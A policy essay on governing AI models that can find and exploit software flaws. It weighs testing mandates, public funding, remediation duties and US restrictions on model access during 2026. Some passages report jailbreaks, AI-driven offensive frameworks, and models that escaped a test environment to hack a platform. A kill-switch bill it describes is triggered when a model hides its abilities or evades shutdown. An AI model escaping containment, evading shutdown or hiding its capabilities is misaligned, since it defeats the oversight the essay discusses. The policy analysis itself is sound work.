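# Government options for software security when AI can find and exploit flaws: testing mandates, public funding, remediation duties and limits on model access

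## How a software flaw becomes an attack, and where a government can step in

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner has not allowed. Criminals use flaws to steal data or to lock organisations out of their own systems for ransom, and governments use them to spy. In spring 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, revealed AI models that could find unknown flaws in old and essential software and use them in attacks. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, such models now do work that only skilled people could do before, faster and on a larger scale.

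Governments can restrict access to the models by delaying, limiting or forbidding their use or release. Or they can get software fixed faster by requiring organisations to test it, paying for security engineering, and legally requiring companies to repair flaws and install the repairs. The choice is awkward because defenders want the same models as attackers.

### From mistake to attack

In an invented example, a volunteer writes a small program called Unpacker and publishes its code for anyone to use and change, which makes it open source. Unpacker opens archives, which are compressed bundles of files, and saves each file in a folder under the name given in the archive. The volunteer forgot to make Unpacker check those names for characters that mean "go up one folder". A carefully built archive can therefore make Unpacker save a file outside the folder and overwrite a program that the computer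 will run later. The missing check is the vulnerability. An attacker who builds such an archive with hostile code inside has an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system.

The volunteer is Unpacker's maintainer, the person who looks after an open-source project, often without pay, and decides which changes go in. A company then builds Unpacker into the appointment system it sells to hospitals. The company is that system's maker (often called the "manufacturer" in law) and can write a patch, a change that removes a vulnerability. A hospital that runs the system on its own computers is an operator. Its staff did not write the code and mostly cannot repair it, but only they can install the patch on the hospital's machines. The roles can overlap. If the company ran the system on its own servers and the hospital used it through a browser, the company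 would be both maker and operator, and installing a patch once would protect every customer.

Nobody notices the gap for six years. Then a security researcher finds it in the code and writes privately to the maintainer (day 0). The maintainer, who has a day job, publishes a patch on day 20. The company has to notice that its product contains Unpacker, build in the new version and check that bookings still work, so it ships an update on day 45. The hospital tests the update on a spare machine, waits for a quiet weekend and installs it on day 80.

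The exposure window is the time during which attackers can find and use a flaw and the patch is not yet installed. It closes on day 80 for this hospital and never closes for a clinic that ignores the update. Its start is harder to date, because the flaw existed for six years but posed little practical danger if finding it took rare skill and nobody with that skill had looked. Anything that makes flaws easier to find opens the window earlier. If an attacker had found this flaw before the researcher did, the hospital would have faced a zero-day, an attack through a flaw for which no patch yet exists.

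The period after day 20 may well be the most dangerous, because anyone can now compare the old Unpacker with the new one, see the added check and work out what was missing. An attacker no longer has to find the flaw from scratch. The hospital's one other option in those sixty days is to take the system off the internet and book appointments by phone. Remediation means dealing with a known vulnerability, whether by writing a patch, installing it or disconnecting the affected system.

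### One search, two uses

Researchers and attackers do the same work on the same code, so a request to look through Unpacker for missing checks reads the same from either. New Zealand's NCSC says in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that finding flaws efficiently is useful to developers, but that malicious actors can use the same discoveries to break into systems faster and at greater scale. This is why people call the skill dual-use.

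Once someone has found a flaw, an attacker needs only an exploit that works once, somewhere, while a defender has to patch every machine that runs the software without breaking anything else. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ), based an argument on this difference in September 2026. As reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), he argued that automated tools do well with clear signals of success, which attackers get because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal. It also happens on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access for a whole company and cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, so defenders cannot let AI act as freely as attackers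 can.

The argument is convincing for the last step, changing systems that people are using, but weaker for the earlier steps. A maker can run the attacker's exploit against a patched copy of its product, confirm that the exploit fails, and run the usual tests before any customer is at risk. These checks give an AI tool fairly good feedback. If that is right, AI should help defenders find flaws and write patches faster well before it speeds up installation, and the bottleneck should move towards the operators.

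The NCSC is more hopeful about the longer run. In its November 2026 annual report, it expected the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own the systems, can watch what happens inside them and can change them, but it said this depends on investment and discipline. The two positions are compatible because defenders are allowed to inspect their systems earlier and more deeply than attackers can, but many don't.

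### What AI has changed by late 2026

In a joint warning on 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, said they expected the most advanced AI models to transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." Most of their advice was not new. They told organisations to patch faster, because AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and singled out operational systems with long update cycles. They also told organisations to disconnect anything that does not need to be online and to replace systems that no longer receive updates.

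AI has since affected every step in the chain, though very unevenly. At the first step, where programmers introduce flaws, AI now writes much of the code. CSIS cites experts who warn that over 10 percent of AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities. More code at that rate means more flaws to find, although the figure doesn't show that AI writes worse code than human programmers, because there is no comparable rate for them.

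The discovery of flaws has changed most. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said on 3 November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The British government has also used advanced models to look for flaws in its own networks. Its DROMOS project began as a four-week pilot and grew to cover live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical, though someone still has to check which are real.

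Operators then have to install these patches. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes one flaw after another that had been hidden for years. Operators have not sped up installation to match. According to the NCSC's annual report, even state-linked hackers often get in because operators have not installed available patches in time.

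The evidence has changed fastest at the attack stage. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. On 1 December the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken the range without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

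The test conditions favored the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff would be harder to attack. But $50 is very little money, and an attacker who fails can try another company.

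The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Chismon et al., 24 November 2026) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory. The attackers used what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security professionals had built these frameworks for authorised attacks on their own clients. They run on cheap open-weight models or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, because anyone can download, run and modify it. Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

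According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the frameworks produce enough noticeable activity for defenders to detect them easily, at least for now. It found that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers' advantages are speed, thoroughness and low cost.

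Martin wrote in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks so far, and reported at the start of November that experts had still not seen one. The NCSC's post of 24 November describes more attacks, but on old weaknesses rather than the thousands of flaws AI has recently found, so it does not quite contradict Martin. Some of the old weaknesses are not software flaws and cannot be patched, such as the NCSC's example of a forgotten key, a digital credential that somebody left exposed. Faster patching would therefore stop only some of the current attacks.

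### Why markets alone provide too little security

Software security is close to a textbook case of what economists call a market failure, in which the decisions that earn firms the most differ from those that serve society best. Flaws are costly, but makers do not compete much on having few of them. Whitehouse complained in June 2025 that engineers already know how to build secure products but that the commercial incentives to do so are too weak.

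Part of the reason is that the losses from an attack fall mostly on people other than the software's maker. If an attacker shuts down the hospital through Unpacker, patients lose their appointments and the hospital loses money, while the company that sold the system may lose a customer. Makers write this division of losses into their contracts. *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how terms of use leave the risk with buyers, users and ultimately society. The NCSC, quoted in The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall*, says that customers, insurers, the government and wider society bear the cost of underinvestment. One estimate puts the cost to the British economy of the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies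 liable for cyber breaches*, connects that figure with the government's decision in October 2026 to consult on who should be liable for breaches.

Operators have a milder form of the same problem. A hack hurts the hospital, but it also hurts patients and suppliers, whose losses do not appear in the hospital's budget when it decides whether to replace an old system this year or next. Horne described the result as decades of "doing tech on the cheap".

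Buyers in complex supply chains also lack sufficient information about how secure products are, according to PQShield's *NCSC*, a security company's summary of the agency's reasoning. The hospital's purchasing office can compare prices and features, but it cannot tell whether the appointment system contains an old copy of Unpacker, and quite possibly the seller could not either. A maker that spends an extra year on security then has a more expensive product that looks the same to buyers as its rival's.

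Open-source code adds another gap. Thousands of companies may build Unpacker into their products, and none of them has to pay the volunteer. All of them would benefit from a careful review of the code, but a company that paid for one would also be helping its competitors, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. CSIS lists the open-source community, small businesses and the old control systems of local utilities among the fragile parts of the system that need outside money and expertise.

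The market can fail to make software secure even when the fix costs little. Joe Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, told The Record that makers of internet-connected devices stopped shipping them with easily guessable passwords only after the British government had passed a law against it. Large technology companies have a stronger incentive to fix flaws because they have reputations and big customers to lose, and they issued patches at record rates in the second half of 2026. The market failure is probably worst among small makers, unpaid maintainers and operators with old equipment. They are also the least able to comply with a new legal duty, which makes it hard to fix the market by law alone.

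AI makes the shortfall more harmful. When skilled attackers were scarce, an organisation could leave a known weakness unfixed for years, and usually no one exploited it. Now software that checks everything and costs very little to run can find the same weakness.

### Where each measure acts

If access restrictions keep attackers from using the best models, attackers are less likely to find the flaw in Unpacker before the researcher does. In June 2026 the White House took a light step in this direction with a voluntary 30-day government review of certain models before release (discussed in Tews 2026, *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*). Restrictions do much less after day 20, when the published patch shows everyone where the flaw was and a weaker model or a person can write the attack. They can also slow the researcher if the researcher is not an approved user.

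Testing mandates speed up the defender's search. A law might require the company to examine its product before selling it, or require the hospital to commission a penetration test, an authorised attack on its own systems to find their weaknesses. Either could bring day 0 forward by years. A penetration test can also find the forgotten key, which no patch would have fixed. But testing only identifies weaknesses, so if repair is slow, more testing mostly adds to the backlog of unrepaired ones.

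Public funding mainly speeds up repair. With a salary, or a paid engineer to help, Unpacker's maintainer might have published the patch on day 3 instead of day 20, making it available 17 days sooner for every product that contains Unpacker. Funding can also pay for the search for flaws. It is the natural measure for maintainers because a legal duty would more likely make them quit than work faster.

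Remediation duties affect repair or installation, depending on who bears them. A duty on makers shortens the time between the report of a flaw and the release of an update to customers. In the example, that is the 25 days the company took after Unpacker's patch came out. A duty on operators applies to the next 35 days, when the update was available but the hospital had not installed it. Better models, tests and grants can all help get the update to the hospital sooner, but its staff still have to choose a weekend to take the booking system offline and install it.

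## The legal forms of restricting access to AI models

Restrictions on access to AI models range from a company choosing to keep a dangerous model from most customers to a government ordering the company to switch it off. Between April and December 2026, the United States tried or debated almost every option in between. American companies make the strongest models, so these choices also affect what people in other countries can use.

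### Staged access run by the developer

The mildest form is staged access, in which chosen defenders get a model before everyone else. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. Its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company did not put it on general sale, but gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, name Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks among the defenders that found and patched flaws this way.

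When a restriction is voluntary, the developer sets all its terms. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that Anthropic limited access to a model because it could outdo human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. No law required the limit, and Anthropic could have dropped it at any time.

The White House reportedly stalled Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more firms, partly because officials worried about a shortage of computing power. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no set threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but it was already on bad terms with the administration and had reason not to worsen relations. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an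 informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

### Voluntary government review

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set out a written procedure for this informal influence. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and, in section 3, covers access to models.

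Under section 3, several agencies develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building a model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and together they then choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

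Under the order, the 30-day government review comes before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, though press reports often describe it as a review before public release. A developer that follows the whole procedure therefore goes through government review, then a period of staged access, then general release. The order sets no length for the staged access.

A developer can refuse all of this. Section 3 rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval of AI models. The order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer apparently could not sue if the government took longer than 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the likely gaps: big developers may stay out, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days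 may be too short to find the risks.

Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order gives officials too much discretion and is an attempt to get around ordinary rulemaking. Ordinary rulemaking requires an American agency to propose a rule in public, take comments and give its reasons, and a court can check whether it did so.

### Mandatory evaluation, with and without a veto

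In the same week, OpenAI proposed a stricter arrangement, a law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones before release. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), CAISI would look for "severe" risks, including cyberattacks, but the proposal does not define "severe". CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a result.

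An evaluation can influence a developer even without a veto. The government would know what the model can do and could warn defenders. The proposal also makes developers liable for severe harms, and a company that ignored a bad result would presumably struggle to defend itself in court. But Khan points out that the proposal covers liability in a single sentence of principle, which Congress would have to turn into a workable standard.

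Under a licensing system, a developer needs an authority's approval before releasing a model. Anthropic proposed a similar system eight days after OpenAI's proposal. It was based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft and would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, had called for developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with new medicines.

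The two systems differ most when the agency is slow. If the agency has no veto, the model is released before the agency has examined it, whereas a licence requirement keeps the model from everyone, including defenders who want it, until the agency decides.

The United States has no licensing law for AI models. In an interview with Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Ball said the executive branch has no clear authority to require vetting before release. Congress would probably have to create that authority.

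### Export controls and the events of June 2026

The executive branch has broad powers over exports. The Commerce Department can forbid companies to pass sensitive technology to foreigners, and US rules can treat sharing it with a foreign national inside the country as an export. The department decides on grounds of national security, and its orders take effect quickly and can stay in force until it withdraws them. In June 2026 the government used these powers to decide which AI models the public could use, although Congress did not design them for that purpose.

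Early that month Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is a limited version of Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. It probably had little choice, because a company that sells access over the internet cannot easily tell which users are foreign nationals.

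The government's stated reason was a potential security issue. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, reports that another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with dangerous requests. The company told administration officials about the jailbreak, but these officials had taken no part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that traces the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials.

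Anthropic complied but said that the concern did not justify the directive and that many openly available models had the same weakness. Over the weekend, more than 100 security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the directive.

Sexton thinks the government had not established that Fable was more dangerous than its competitors. He writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but the government issued no order against it. He asks whether the administration was inclined to punish Anthropic, which was then in court against the Defense Department. The public record is not enough to answer that question. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, so most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Anthropic and the press.

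OpenAI was the next company to restrict access. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but the government asked it to start with a small group of partners, and it agreed, although no published order compelled it to. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the change "bad news" when he announced it, and the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

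Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the partners. OpenAI said it had told officials which partners were taking part. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that officials had to approve each partner individually.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. But Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. Perhaps the government eased the restrictions in late June and gave final approval a week later. Sexton notes that the government did not explain why it had lifted the directive against Anthropic or what had changed to make the model safe.

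### The review framework nobody has published

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten technology companies went to the White House to read it in private. According to 高, it was unclear afterwards whether the text was final, and the White House had not put any one official in charge.

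The most important known detail of the framework is its exemption for open-weight models, which *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the framework. The best American closed models were more capable than open-weight models at the time, so the government was reviewing the strongest products first. But many of the AI-assisted attacks that the UK's NCSC described in November used cheap open-weight models.

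Including open-weight models would not be simple. A reviewer can clear a closed model partly because of its safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the standard for clearing an open-weight model might therefore be impossibly high. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

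In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps large companies, because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not released the text as of 10 September. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version appears to have come out since.

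Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, believes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the think tank published in August, argues that no single step created a licence but that the steps together work like one. The government sets the standard that a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. Developers had seen what happened to Anthropic on 12 June, so OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused the government's request two weeks later.

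Ball, who comes from the other political side, reached the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), writing that the order had set up a "de facto involuntary" system of approval. The system is legally voluntary, since the order explicitly rules out licensing and OpenAI agreed to the delay. It is less clearly voluntary in practice, because the Commerce Department can stop a release with an export order whether or not the developer has joined the programme. However, Conner and Ball were generalising from two short interventions in a single month.

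Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the lack of limits. A proper licensing law would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal, and companies have neither. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

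The White House has since turned to a separate accord, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies committed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

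In the latest development, the companies had agreed by 6 December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). None of the announced terms would let an auditor stop a release.

### Emergency powers and the bills in Congress

A government can also leave releases alone and keep the power to shut a model down later. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give this power to the secretary of homeland security, who would first consult the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the text. The secretary could order a company to shut down or slow a model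 if, for example:

- the model tried to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order;
- its conduct led to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- its developer lost control of it.

The bill would require companies to report incidents and build the technical means to shut their models down. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally only to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day. Its sponsors announced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

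A kill switch suits that kind of accident, where the developer still runs the model on computers it controls. It would do much less against a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model.

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026, relies mainly on private auditors. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.

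An independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, would also assess any "very large" developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The bill would not require a licence for the models themselves. The auditor would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

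If an auditor concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, according to Sexton's reading of the bill. The secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, even if it was still in development.

To count as "catastrophic" under the bill, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to involve particular conduct, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack that locks one hospital out of its appointment system would fall far short of that threshold. Even the hack of Jaguar Land Rover might not qualify, because the £1.9 billion estimate covers losses across the British economy, while the bill counts only damage to or loss of property.

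The computing threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, which is only a rough guide to how well the model can hack. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so a regulator might want to lower the threshold over time. The bill lets officials raise it but not lower it.

Neither bill looks close to becoming law. At the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

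### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

Sexton argues that Congress should require a review of every frontier model and keep any that fail it off the market. He writes that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and would never let companies in those industries withdraw from a safety check whenever they liked.

Sexton's better argument, which draws on the events of June, is that the government already has a veto over AI models and uses it unpredictably, so a single report of a jailbreak can take a product away from users around the world. Opponents of vetting fear that it would create such a veto, but a statute could limit the existing one. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to have a time limit and be reversible where possible. He also wants reviewers to disclose as much of their reasoning as they can, and trusted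 defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first.

The events of June support this argument only in part. Fable had already been through safety evaluations when another company found the jailbreak, and a compulsory review before release might have missed it too. Sexton recognises this problem. He calls a finding of safety "an assessment, not a scientific fact" and wants checks to continue after release. But a law of this kind would then need to include a power to withdraw models already in use, and most of the difficult decisions in June were about such withdrawals.

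Sexton sees two candidates for reviewer, CAISI and private auditors. CAISI could consult classified intelligence more easily, but government agencies can be slow, and the White House could pressure an agency that controlled releases. Private auditors might be quicker and harder for politicians to influence, but the companies they audit would pay them. Sexton also criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring an auditor or official to decide, before a model is released, whether it should be.

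Reviewers need enough staff. Khan objects to OpenAI's proposal on the grounds that if developers may release a model once the deadline passes, the requirement binds them only as far as CAISI can keep up with every new release. Reviewers also lack good methods. Experts have not agreed on how to measure even a model's cyber abilities, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins judge that neither the government nor private auditors are ready to evaluate models at scale.

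Requiring a licence would prevent models from being released without review, but an understaffed agency would either delay every release or approve models without examining them closely. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. The larger sum is about 3 percent of the minimum average annual AI spending that makes a company "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, so cost is a poor reason to leave the reviewing agency understaffed.

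## How much time access restrictions buy, and what they cost defenders

An access restriction protects people only while attackers have no equally capable substitute for the restricted model. Suppose a developer could put a model on sale on 1 April but gives it only to selected defenders, and attackers can first use a comparable model on 1 September. The restriction delays attackers by at most five months, or less if they get the original sooner through theft or illegal resale. The delay helps only if software makers and operators use it to patch.

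Attackers who can't get access to a restricted model can use an open-weight model, a rival company's closed model with weak safeguards, or, if they are experts, a weaker model. Open-weight models matter most because attackers can run them without being monitored, so several groups have tried to measure how far these models trail the best closed ones.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) found a much shorter lag on an index of general ability, where China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days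 before.

The two estimates cover different skills and different models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, after Barry's estimate. Raschka's figure also depends on the date. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's developer published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka compares open-weight models only with publicly available closed models, so defenders who get a stronger model through staged access may have a head start of more than 93 days.

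Open-weight models don't always lag further behind closed models in hacking than in other work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched a closed model from February in cyber skills but only one from the previous December in overall ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite pattern for open-weight models generally, because it put their overall lag at four months in May.

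The lag also depends on the kind of cyber task. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model, it found a lag of four months on short, separate tasks but nearly seven on long simulated attacks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. But AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. That jump may be why Epoch's October figure is at the top of AISI's range.

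Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. If the same holds for hacking, attackers have to wait longer for comparable open models than public scores suggest.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic researchers consider the two models comparable because both can build complete exploits without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). If they are right, the head start lasted a little under five months, counting to the planned release of the weights.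 Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting an open rival as dangerous, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

### What an expert can do with a small model

Attackers may not need a strong model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the ability to find flaws comes from the whole system, including the model, the software around it and the method of testing.

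In their main experiment, the researchers tested a model small enough to run on a laptop, far weaker than anything a government would restrict, on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine vulnerabilities. When the model worked alongside components the researchers had prepared by hand, such as rules for spotting suspicious code, the system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. Without these components, the model pointed to two of the nine flawed lines and could not trigger any of the flaws.

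The model did very little in either setup, despite the striking gap between them. Conventional analysis tools did almost all the work in the successful setup, and the researchers had refined the system over five versions against the same nine flaws. The experiment therefore mainly shows that experts with good tools can find flaws they have prepared for, which was true before AI. It cannot show how much a restricted model would add, because the researchers never tried a larger one. Riegler and colleagues admit this and call restriction "necessary but not sufficient".

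The result can even support restrictions. If weak models don't help unskilled attackers, governments can restrict only the models that can do an expert's work by themselves. The paper counters that governments worry most about state-backed groups and organised criminals, who already have experts, and that anyone can use an expert's tools once they are public. The autumn attacks partly support this, because the attackers used frameworks that security professionals had built. But they targeted old weaknesses, so the shared tools have not yet visibly helped them find new ones.

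The paper cites a better test, an experiment called AgentFlow, in which a program searched automatically for the best software to put around an open-weight model. The resulting system found ten unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, all confirmed by the browser's maker. The search took seven days on a cluster of 192 processors, which is expensive for a lone criminal but not for a state. Apparently, an older model with enough computing power can replace a newer one for some work.

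Riegler and colleagues also cite AISI's tests of the two closed models that made the jump in April. The models scored about the same on expert-level tasks, with 71.4% for OpenAI's model and 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI's model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's in three of ten. AISI published the OpenAI results 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Riegler and colleagues conclude that this class of ability had already spread.

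The capability had spread to a second American company, but not necessarily to attackers. OpenAI's model was also closed, and OpenAI could monitor it. The scores do show that restricting one company's model achieves little if a rival's equivalent stays on sale. The June order had this weakness. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that while Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI made its own cyber model more permissive, and that this model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

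In the paper's other experiment, researchers made 225 automated attempts to get past the safeguards of each of two older models. An AI judge counted 40% of the attempts on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but when one author read the answers, none contained usable harmful content. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the author found such content in 45.8%. One person's reading is weak evidence, though three automated graders using a published standard ranked the models in the same order. A government that acts on a raw count of jailbreaks could easily restrict a fairly safe model.

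The order against Anthropic followed a report of a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has since drafted a scale that scores a jailbreak at zero if publicly available tools can readily produce the same result. That seems the right test because it accounts for whether attackers have a substitute.

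### The case for buying time

Extra time helps defenders most just after a jump in AI ability, when old software is full of flaws that nobody could find before. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached malicious users. The number that makers repaired and operators patched must be smaller, but some makers, including Mozilla, did repair flaws in time. Even Z.ai, which favours open release, used its two-week delay to give selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3.

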